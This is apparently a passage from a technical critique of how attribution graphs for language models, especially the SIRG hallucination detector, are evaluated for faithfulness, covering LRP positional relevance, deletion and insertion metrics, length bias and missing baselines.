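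The two versions of the test also overlap. With ten fragments, the third step of the generation version and the seventh step of the pruning version both leave only the three most relevant fragments in place. If both versions use the same ranking and the same kind of mask, they give the model the same inputs in the opposite order, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Unlike the deletion test, neither version removes the most relevant fragment while the rest of the text is still there.

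Hu and colleagues don't specify whether the masked fragments include earlier lines of the answer. If they masked only the context, the test gives no evidence about edges between answer fragments, which matter most to their account of hallucination.

### What the standard LRP rules leave out

The protocol comes from Bakish and colleagues, who applied it to single tokens to study the effect of leaving positional encoding out of the LRP rules.

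Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding at the input. Suppose the embedding contributes 4 to a unit and the position vector contributes 1. One-fifth of that unit's relevance then goes to the position vector. A method that reports only the embedding's share omits that fifth, so relevance is not conserved.

Llama and Qwen, the model families in the SIRG experiments, instead encode position by rotating the query and key vectors in every attention layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues use a simplified example of this design to show that the standard rules can give unfaithful scores when a task depends heavily on position.

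The remedy treats each input as a token paired with a position in every layer. The position receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. The method then sums the positive relevance of the token and of its positions. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in the generation test. AUAC is the area under the curve of the model's score (higher is better), and AU-MSE is the area under the squared error (lower is better).

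| Scores used | AUAC, multiple choice | AU-MSE, multiple choice | AUAC, next token | AU-MSE, next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.4 | 0.559 | 41.7 |
| Position only | 0.374 | 61.0 | 0.557 | 40.5 |
| Token and position | 0.377 | 61.3 | 0.562 | 40.5 |

The position scores alone do about as well as AttnLRP, or better. But they also reflect content, because the queries and keys that pass relevance to them depend partly on what the tokens mean.

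SIRG uses the AttnLRP rules, so its graphs also leave out positional relevance, and no later filtering or averaging can restore it. The effect may be modest for long answers. In next-token prediction, the task closest to explaining generated text, adding positional relevance improved AUAC by about 0.5% and AU-MSE by about 3%. Bakish and colleagues suggest that shifts in relevance matter less in long texts. The loss could be larger for edges that depend on order, such as when a model continues a numbered list.

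Some of the improvement also depends on how the method collects position scores. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, the full method raised AUAC from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. A version that did not collect positive scores separately in each layer reached only 0.759, below AttnLRP.

### Beyond the order of removal

RISE depends only on the order of the scores, while Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), the other measure Walker and Ewetz used for CAGE, also depends on their size. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, MAS compares the share of the total attribution score that belongs to the inputs changed so far with the change in the model's response, and includes the mismatch in the curve.

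Suppose removing three fragments in turn lowers a probability from 1 to 0.3, then to 0.1 and then to 0. One method scores the fragments 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and another scores them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Both methods have the same RISE because they rank the fragments in the same order. But the first removal lowers the probability by 0.70, which matches the first method's score for that fragment and differs from the second method's by 0.30, so the second method has a worse MAS.

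When a graph displays edge weights, their sizes matter because readers will take an edge of 0.6 to be twice as strong as one of 0.3. SIRG's published test checks the order of the sources but not whether the weights are proportional to the sources' effects.

The insertion test reverses the deletion test. It starts with all the inputs masked, restores them from the highest score to the lowest, and measures how fast the original response recovers, so a larger area under the curve is better. SIRG's generation test is an insertion test.

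Two related measures use a selected set of inputs instead of a full ranking. Sufficiency measures how well the model reproduces its output from the selected inputs alone. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when we remove those inputs and keep everything else. Papers differ in whether higher or lower scores are better, and some report the output that remains after removal, where lower is better.

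Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, applied both measures to whole sentences. They gave a model a list of facts about a person and had it write a short biography. An attribution method then selected the facts behind one sentence of the biography. They measured how much of that sentence's log-likelihood remained with only the selected facts, and how much remained without them. The difference between the two is the faithfulness gap. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 (the empty prompt) to 1 (the full prompt):

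| Selection method | Only selected facts | Without selected facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.922 | 0.197 | 0.725 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.830 | 0.409 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.124 |
| Random | 0.420 | 0.600 | −0.180 |

ESCI is Rezaee and colleagues' own method, a small trained network that selects sentences without access to the language model's internals. String matching has by far the largest gap, even though it looks only for similar wording in the fact and the sentence.

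### Removing part of a token

The measures above either keep an input or remove it, so tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 count the same once both are selected. Soft versions remove each token to a degree that depends on its score. Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed them for classifiers, and *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapted them to text generation.

To measure soft sufficiency, Zhao and Shan keep each part of a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and set the rest to zero. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its embedding. To measure soft comprehensiveness, they reverse the probabilities, so the same token loses about 80%.

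With a classifier, the measures use the change in the probability of the predicted label. That worked poorly for generation, because almost any perturbation removed most of the probability of one particular token out of a large vocabulary. Zhao and Shan therefore compare the whole predicted distribution *p* with the distribution *p′* after perturbation, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{w}\left(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{p'_w}\right)^2}$$

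The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If *H*<sub>0</sub> is the distance when the whole input is zero, *H*<sub>keep</sub> the distance when high-scoring tokens mostly stay, and *H*<sub>remove</sub> the distance when they mostly go, the two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

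For distances of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, both come to 0.75. Higher is better for both.

Zhao and Shan compared their method, ReAGent, with seven others on six GPT and OPT models. They report the logarithm of the ratio between each score and the score of random attributions, so a value below zero is worse than random. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. Several established methods, including attention, input × gradient and LIME, averaged below zero on some tasks.

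### Objections to masking, and replies

A model rarely sees text with missing tokens or zeroed embeddings during training, so a drop in probability may occur because the input is unusual, not because information was lost. One way to address this is to fill the gaps with plausible words. ReAGent computes scores by replacing 30% of the tokens at a time with predictions from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and recording how far the target's probability falls.

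However, natural replacements did not clearly produce better scores. When Zhao and Shan replaced tokens with random words from the vocabulary instead, Soft-NC was higher for all six models and Soft-NS was higher for four. RoBERTa's main advantage was speed, with about 240 steps instead of 4,000 for the smallest GPT model. The comparison may favour unnatural replacements, because the soft measures set embeddings to zero, which makes the test inputs unnatural even when the scoring method uses natural replacements.

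Infilling would also make for useful experiments, but they wouldn't measure the effect of removing information. If RoBERTa predicts the original word, the information is still there. If it changes "220°C" to "200°C" in a recipe, the passage contradicts the answer instead of leaving the temperature out.

A second reply is to disturb the input less. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time. It finds the largest amount of noise that can be added to each token without changing the model's prediction. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn, so that no single perturbation should change the prediction, and scores the token by the fall in probability. Noiser had higher average faithfulness than nine other methods on all three of its tasks, but Ghasemi Madani and colleagues measured this with the soft metrics,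 which again zero parts of the input.

Removing only one of several duplicate passages may change nothing, so they should be removed together. With 20 source fragments there are 190 pairs, so a practical test would start with similarly worded fragments, such as the repeated sentences about toasting in the sesame passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove several sentences at once when they delete the top three or five, but this finds a duplicate only if the method ranked it near the top.

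Running both insertion and deletion also helps identify duplicates. If a passage restores the answer on its own but removing it changes nothing, another source probably contains the same information. If that source is the model's training, even removing the passages together will have little effect.

### Scores that win by keeping more text

The soft measures have another flaw, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified. A token's score sets the probability of keeping it, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. Its sufficiency then improves even if it can't tell which words matter. Huang and Chan measured this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

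| Method | Expected words kept | Uncorrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Four gradient methods | 18–21 | 0.086–0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second out of eight methods. Grad-ELLM, which came first, is Huang and Chan's own method and combines gradients with attention.

Their correction gives every method the same expected share of retained words, π. It raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the average of the *m* scores equals π:

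$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If four words have scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, their average score is 0.375, so the test would keep 1.5 words on average. With α = 2, the scores become 0.81, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01, which preserves their ranking but reduces the average number of words kept to about one. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random perturbations at each value, and report the area under the curve.

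After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of nine methods for both Llama and Mistral. They still came sixth, or tied for sixth, on comprehensiveness. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the task needs more context or because the methods incorrectly identify which words matter most.

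ReAGent, which had done well on the uncorrected measures, had the second-lowest average sufficiency for both models. Huang and Chan used different models and limited ReAGent to far fewer steps to save time, so this doesn't refute the earlier results. But those results and Noiser's need repeating with the correction.

The remaining input can still be unnatural when the share of retained words is fixed, so Huang and Chan ran another version of the test in which the model reuses the attention weights from the original text. The result then depends mainly on the content of the missing words rather than on how the model redirects its attention around the gaps. With Llama, random scores again had the lowest sufficiency of the nine methods.

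The same bias can affect tests on fragments, even when every method removes the same number of them. Suppose there are ten source fragments, one with 60 tokens and nine with 15 each. Adding the longest first restores 31% of the text in one step, whereas adding a random fragment restores 10% on average. A ranking based on length alone could beat a random order. SIRG's maximum rule favours long fragments. Hu and colleagues don't say whether each step of their test covers an equal number of fragments or tokens.

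A length-matched control would solve this. For each fragment the graph selects, the tester would also remove other text of the same length and compare the effects. Plotting the curves against the share of tokens removed, instead of the number of fragments removed, would also help.

The number of selected fragments also affects the result. In Rezaee and colleagues' test, the random method selects only a few facts. Keeping only those facts preserves much less of the sentence than removing them does, so a negative gap is expected. A random selection is a fair baseline only if it is the same size as the selection it is compared with.

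### A good ranking with wrong edges

Even a carefully controlled ranking test can miss errors in a graph. In an invented example, an answer has two lines and its context has three passages. The table gives the drop in each line's log-probability when we remove each passage, and the scores from a graph that has swapped the two lines' sources.

| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
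| Effect of removal on line 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removal on line 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Graph's score for line 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Graph's score for line 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect on the answer | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total score in the graph | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Both of the graph's edges are wrong, but it would still get the best possible RISE and MAS scores for the whole answer, because it ranks A first, B second and C last and its totals match the measured effects. A reader who wanted to check line 1 would look in passage B and find nothing relevant.

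SIRG's test could detect this error because it measures the score of a target fragment, not of the whole answer. But it couldn't detect a graph with too many edges. Suppose a line has 20 possible sources, only two of which have any effect, and the graph ranks those two first. With *k* = 15, the best setting for SIRG's detector, 13 of the graph's 15 edges come from sources that have no effect, but the ranking is still perfect.

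A graph may also include the right source but show the wrong path from it. In the earlier film example, a passage leads the model to write "Ortega", which in turn leads it to write "She". An edge straight from the passage to "She" would be wrong, even though the passage is the original source. To detect this error, we would have to remove the passage while keeping "Ortega" in the answer. If the probability of "She" doesn't change, there is no direct edge. If we instead remove the passage and let the model write the whole answer again, we measure the passage's total influence, which path-tracing methods such as CAGE and FlashTrace are meant to estimate.

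### Checking individual edges

The most direct check is to remove each source fragment in turn and compare the drop in the target's log-probability with the edge weight. One run without a fragment gives the new log-probabilities of all the answer's lines. For an answer of 300 tokens in 10 lines, with 100 context fragments, removing each context fragment and each of the first nine answer lines takes 109 runs, plus one for the original text. Those runs measure the effects behind all 1,045 possible edges. Building the SIRG graph itself takes 300 backward passes.

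We could then count how many of the graph's edges correspond to a real effect, and how many strong effects have no edge. We would again need to remove duplicates jointly, so some disagreements would not be errors in the graph.

Rezaee and colleagues ran a version of this check on sentences. They summed the token scores of four attribution methods within each prompt sentence, and tested whether the top sentence was one of the two whose removal lowered the target's log-likelihood most:

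| Token scores summed by sentence | Top sentence among the two largest effects |
|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 48.8% |
| Attention, last layer | 43.2% |
| Input × gradient | 25.1% |
| Attention rollout | 11.9% |

The prompts average about 15 sentences, so a random choice would be right about 13% of the time. Attention rollout does no better than chance, and the best method is wrong in more than half the cases. The test doesn't include LRP, and SIRG takes a maximum instead of a sum, so the figures don't apply directly to SIRG. But they show that a method can look reasonable at the token level and still pick the wrong sentence.

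Edges between answer fragments need a different check, because deleting a line from a list also disrupts its numbering and layout. It is better to edit the earlier line and recalculate the probability of the later one, keeping the later line's text fixed. For the sesame-milk line, one edit could change the use described in the previous item but keep its format, and another could remove the number and citation but keep the content. If only the second edit makes the sesame-milk line less likely, the edge reflects the list's format and shouldn't be taken as a sign that the model invented the recipe from its own earlier words. Hu and colleagues report no such experiment. Dong and colleagues came closer when they masked tokens in a model's reasoning and let it continue, but they measured changes in the final answer, not in particular edges.

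A graph should also beat simple alternatives built without the model's internals. Three are easy to produce:

- A random graph with the same number of edges and sources of similar length.
- A most-recent graph, which links each target to the fragments just before it.
- A word-overlap graph, which links each target to the fragments that share the most content words with it.

SIRG's published test uses only a random order as a baseline. The most-recent graph is harder to beat on edges between answer fragments, because a model's next words often depend on the text just before them. Word overlap is a harder baseline for edges from the context, as string matching's large gap in Rezaee and colleagues' test shows. The biographies in that test suit string matching because the model was told to use only the listed facts and could copy much of their wording.

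The results also depend on the measure. Rezaee and colleagues had the model write a new biography from the selected facts, and used another model to judge whether that biography still implied the original sentence. By this measure, string matching had a gap of 0.060 with Llama, behind ESCI's 0.108 and LIME's 0.131. But with Gemma-2-9B, its gap of 0.180 was still larger than the 0.160 for summed GradientSHAP scores. One weakness of this measure is that the judge's only options are agreement and contradiction, with none for a new biography that leaves the fact out.

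The most informative targets are those for which the attribution graph and the word-overlap graph identify different sources. If removing the attribution graph's source has the larger effect, that graph contains information that the wording alone doesn't. A test on every target could hide this, because the two graphs will often match on copied sentences.

Another check is to change the fragment boundaries, which should make little difference to the graph. We could merge two neighbouring sentences into one fragment, or split a long line into claims, and rebuild the graph from the same token scores. The model's computation hasn't changed, so a source that gains or loses an edge does so only because of the boundaries. A merged fragment's score should be compared with the effect of removing both sentences together, but SIRG's rule gives the fragment the higher of their two scores.

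Paraphrasing a passage can change what the model does, so the test has to measure the model's behavior as well as the edge weight. If a paraphrase barely changes the target's probability and the effect of removing the passage, but the edge weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the edge depends on wording that made little difference to the model. If the removal effect also falls, the graph may have tracked a real change. Swapping the order of two passages would work the same way, and would also test the positional information that the standard LRP rules leave out.

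## What success at detecting hallucinations shows about the graph

Hu and colleagues built SIRG to detect hallucinations, and its F1 scores are higher than LRP4RAG's in all four of their comparisons. But the detector works on the text of the fragments, so it could score well even if the graph's edges were wrong. Its scores are therefore not good evidence that the graph captures the model's internal dependencies.

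### From the graph to a verdict

The detector checks one answer fragment at a time. It joins the text of the fragment's selected sources to the fragment and passes the result to AlignScore, a small model with 124 million parameters that was already trained to judge whether two texts agree. AlignScore is based on RoBERTa, and its training data came from seven tasks, including fact verification, paraphrase and summarization, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024).

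Hu and colleagues fine-tune AlignScore to label each fragment as sound or hallucinated, and keep the version with the best F1. They don't say whether they chose that version using data separate from the test answers. If they chose it using the test answers, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

The last step turns the fragment labels into a verdict on the answer. An answer with *n* fragments, of which *n*<sub>fail</sub> fail the check, counts as correct if

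$$\frac{n_{\text{fail}}}{n} \le \alpha$$

With α = 0, one failing fragment is enough to flag the answer. The answer about sesame seeds has 12 lines, counting its introduction and closing remark. If only the sesame-milk line fails, the share of failing fragments is 0.083, so the answer passes at α = 0.1 even though the detector found the hallucination. SIRG treats a one-paragraph answer as a single fragment, so the share is either 0 or 1, and any α below 1 gives the same result.

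The sources can include earlier lines of the answer, and the published formula doesn't mark which sources are earlier lines and which are passages. Suppose a recipe answer invents the instruction "Soak the beans overnight" and continues with "Drain the soaked beans". If the first line is among the sources of the second, AlignScore may rate the two as consistent, although no passage mentions soaking. The theory behind SIRG is that hallucinated fragments depend more on earlier output than on the context. Without a marker, the detector would have to infer from the wording which sources are earlier output.

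### The scores

In this table, correct answers are the positive class for precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the detector accepts.

| Dataset and answering model | SIRG precision | SIRG recall | SIRG F1 | LRP4RAG precision | LRP4RAG F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-7B | 73.64% | 79.83% | 76.61% | 71.18% | 73.54% |
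| RAGTruth, Llama-13B | 78.48% | 85.51% | 81.84% | 77.14% | 75.86% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-3B | 72.10% | 95.49% | 82.17% | 80.55% | 81.71% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.21% | 96.00% | 89.71% | 79.60% | 80.80% |

The paper's text gives 89.17% for the last SIRG score, but the precision and recall in its table produce 89.71%.

With this choice of positive class, a detector can get a high F1 by accepting almost everything. Accepting all 989 RAGTruth answers would give an F1 of 65.3% for Llama-7B and 74.7% for Llama-13B. For Llama-13B, LRP4RAG scores only about one point above that, and SIRG scores seven points above it.

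The effect also appears when Hu and colleagues vary α. At α = 0.4 on the Llama-13B answers, SIRG accepts every correct answer with a precision of 72.86%, which gives an F1 of 84.3%, compared with 81.84% in the main result. But judging by the percentages, it also accepts about 54 hallucinated answers at this setting, compared with 34 in the main result.

On Qwen2.5-3B, SIRG's F1 is only half a point above LRP4RAG's, but its precision is more than eight points lower. About 28% of the answers that SIRG accepts are hallucinated, compared with 19% for LRP4RAG. Someone who wants to avoid hallucinations might well prefer LRP4RAG for this model.

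The RAGTruth results are stronger, but the test sets are small. SIRG's percentages fit test sets with 119 correct answers for Llama-7B and 145 for Llama-13B, about a quarter of each model's correct answers. If the test sets also contain a quarter of the hallucinated answers, SIRG's accuracy is roughly 77% for both models, compared with 73.4% and 71.7% for LRP4RAG. With about 250 test answers, the standard error of SIRG's accuracy is nearly three points, so its lead on Llama-7B could be due to chance, while its larger lead on Llama-13B is less likely to be.

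### Two systems that differ in many ways

Hu and colleagues credit SIRG's advantage to its finer processing of attribution scores. But they compare it with the version of LRP4RAG that needs no training and prompts a language model to check selected sentences, while SIRG fine-tunes its detector on labelled examples from the same dataset. The two systems also use different models to judge the text, so the difference in F1 doesn't measure the effect of the graph.

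Fine-tuning alone could explain much of the gain. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on several datasets of answers and found that supervised fine-tuning helped particularly on RAGTruth. In *RAGTruth* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B reached an average F1 of 78.7% on the test set.

The SIRG paper includes fine-tuned language models as baselines, but its table makes them look worse than they are. It lists an F1 of 37.62% for a fine-tuned Llama-7B on the Llama-13B answers. That model's precision and recall fit the class counts only if hallucinated answers are the positive class, whereas SIRG's scores use correct answers as the positive class. Scored the same way as SIRG, the fine-tuned Llama-7B would have an F1 of about 75%, and SIRG would lead by about 7 points instead of 44.

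The Dolly comparison has a further problem, because the two systems used different samples. The SIRG paper included only questions to be answered from a supplied text, while the LRP4RAG paper also included classification, information extraction and brainstorming. LRP4RAG's Dolly scores are identical in both papers, so the SIRG paper appears to have copied them instead of running LRP4RAG on its own sample.

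The Dolly labels are also a poor test of faithfulness hallucination. GPT-4 assigned them by comparing each answer with a standard answer, not with the context. The answer about the Mauritius fody consists of sentences copied from the context, but GPT-4 labeled it a hallucination because it doesn't describe the bird's appearance. A faithful graph of that answer would probably show strong links to the context.

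### Useful sources and sources the model used

The detector compares texts, so it needs sources that help it check a claim. A faithful graph is meant to show the sources the model used, which may not be the ones that help check the claim.

A less faithful graph can give the detector better evidence. Suppose a passage says that a ferry leaves at 9:40, but the model writes a departure time without using the passage. A faithful graph would then have no edge from the passage. If the model writes "9:40" because it learned the timetable in training, the detector might wrongly reject a supported claim. If it writes "9:15", the detector would lack the passage that contradicts it. A graph based on word overlap would probably include the passage in both cases, because both sentences mention the ferry. AlignScore could then find support for "9:40" or detect the contradiction with "9:15".

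A detector can perform well using only text, without the model's internals. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025), from the company Deepchecks, describes a system that retrieves relevant parts of the context for each claim and uses another model to judge whether they support it. On RAGTruth, its basic version reached an F1 of 72%, and a later version with a proprietary model reached 83% without training on the dataset. These figures cover three kinds of task and aren't directly comparable with SIRG's.

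SIRG works best with 15 sources for each fragment, while the adaptive rule usually keeps one or two. This also suggests that the detector benefits from having plenty of text. If a context has 20 sentences and only one is needed to check a claim, 15 random sentences would include it 75% of the time, compared with 5% for a single random sentence. The choice of sources therefore matters much more with one source than with 15, and comparing SIRG with random selection would be most informative with one source.

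### The missing comparisons

To find out what the graph contributes, we would keep AlignScore and its fine-tuning the same and change only the sources. Hu and colleagues report none of these four comparisons:

| Sources given to AlignScore | What it would mean if detection were as good as SIRG's |
|---|---|
| The full context | Selecting sources doesn't improve detection |
| Fragments retrieved by similarity to the target | Selection helps, but doesn't require the model's internals |
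| Random fragments of the same number and length | The detector needs enough text, but not particular sources |
| Sources from the same graph built with unfiltered tokens | The word filter doesn't improve detection |

The full-context version would be easy to run because AlignScore already has a procedure for long texts. It splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens, compares each sentence of the answer with every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores. The three sesame passages would probably fit into two chunks. Also running AlignScore without fine-tuning would show how much of SIRG's performance comes from training on these datasets.

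The closest published evidence is the LRP4RAG ablation on Dolly. Hu and colleagues found that checking the answer against sentences selected by attribution helped, but less than checking it against sentences a language model had picked by reading. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if another set of text-based sources replaced the attribution-based set.

A text-only detector would also be much faster. LRP4RAG's backward pass takes 0.131 seconds per token, compared with 0.045 seconds to generate the token. A 300-token answer therefore needs about 39 seconds of attribution before detection begins.

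Longer contexts than RAGTruth's would be a better test of whether selecting sources helps. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower for contexts of more than 5,000 characters than for short ones, so selecting the right sentences might help more with long contexts.

Winning all these comparisons would show only that SIRG's sources are useful for detection. A win over sources retrieved by similarity would still be interesting, because it would mean that the model's internals contain information that a search of the text misses.

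### Finding the error within an answer

A fragment graph has a practical advantage over a single score for the whole answer. When SIRG flags the answer about sesame seeds, it can show which line failed and which sources the detector compared it with, so a person can check one claim instead of twelve. LRP4RAG's classifiers give only one label for the whole answer.

SIRG's published scores don't measure this advantage. If the detector rejects the supported line about tahini dressing and accepts the one about sesame milk, the answer still counts as a correct detection at α = 0. RAGTruth would allow a stricter test because its annotators marked the hallucinated words. *RAGTruth* measures how well a detector locates them by counting the characters that the predicted and marked passages share. The same measure would work for SIRG's fragments, although a long line with one invented word would score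 poorly.

Good localisation would make SIRG more useful, but it would not prove that the edges are faithful. Full-context AlignScore also scores each sentence separately and can identify the passage that best matches it.

### Detectors that use the graph itself

Detectors that use the graph's own properties instead of the text of its nodes provide better evidence that internal graphs contain a useful signal. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied circuit tracing to Llama 3 8B's answers to questions requiring several passages. To build the graphs, they replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are trained substitutes that represent each block's computation as a small set of active features. They then combined the features at each token position.

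For each of three datasets, 500 graphs of correct answers were compared with 500 graphs of wrong ones. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their flow of information depended less on a single central node. Some of these measures depend on the size of the graph, so differences in the length of questions or answers could explain part of the pattern.

Guo and colleagues then trained a neural network to classify the graphs, using half of them for training and validation and half for testing. Its accuracy was 11.53% higher on average than that of the language model judging its own answers, which is a weak baseline. A fine-tuned AlignScore given the same passages would be a better baseline, because it would show whether the graph adds anything to a good text-based check.

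Their results also complicate SIRG's account of hallucination. In a test with 667 questions, they mixed supporting passages with irrelevant ones. Wrong answers had stronger links from the question to answer tokens that matched the retrieved text, while correct answers had stronger links among the question's own tokens. A wrong answer can therefore depend strongly on the context if the model relies on the wrong passage. Such an answer may still agree with the context, so it would not necessarily be a faithfulness hallucination.

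Guo and colleagues used this finding to adjust the model's attention as it processed the questions. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved text. In the higher layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports their broad diagnosis, but they appear to have found the pattern and tested the fix on the same 667 questions. The intervention also changed attention between whole regions of text, so it doesn't test individual edges.

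In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) also used transcoders to build a graph for each step of reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. They summarised each graph as a list of numbers, including the number of active features, the strength of their activity and the density of connections. A classifier used this list to predict whether the step was wrong.

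The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The baselines use the model's output probabilities or its hidden states.

| Task | Best baseline | Graph classifier | Share of steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.45% | 92.47% | 1.2% |
| Boolean logic | 58.81% | 75.87% | 0.2% |
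| GSM8K | 62.55% | 70.17% | 6.6% |

The signal is strong for arithmetic, but the classifier still raises many false alarms because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would catch about 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. It reached only 57.04% on GSM8K when trained on arithmetic, below the best baseline. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well on GSM8K as one trained only on GSM8K, so the patterns seem to differ between tasks without conflicting.

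In an ablation on arithmetic, the connections between nodes contributed little to this success. Removing the measures of graph structure lowered AUROC from 92.47% to 90.89%, while removing those of the features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.31%. A detector can therefore perform well with a graph whose edges add little.

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues traced the computation at the last token of a step, after the model had already written any error. The graph may therefore capture the model's reaction to an error as well as the error's cause. When they used the last token before the step began, AUROC on arithmetic fell to 85.95%, still well above the baselines.

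They also tested whether changing features in the graph could correct an error. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 7 by 14 too early. When the researchers set a highly active feature in the graph associated with multiplication to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other, the expression was −(5 + 4 × 9), and the model subtracted 41 from −1 to get −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature led it to multiply −1 by 41 and correctly get −41.

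These interventions show that the features can affect the answer, which a detection score alone can't establish. But they are only two selected examples, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such changes succeed or whether changing other active features would work as well.
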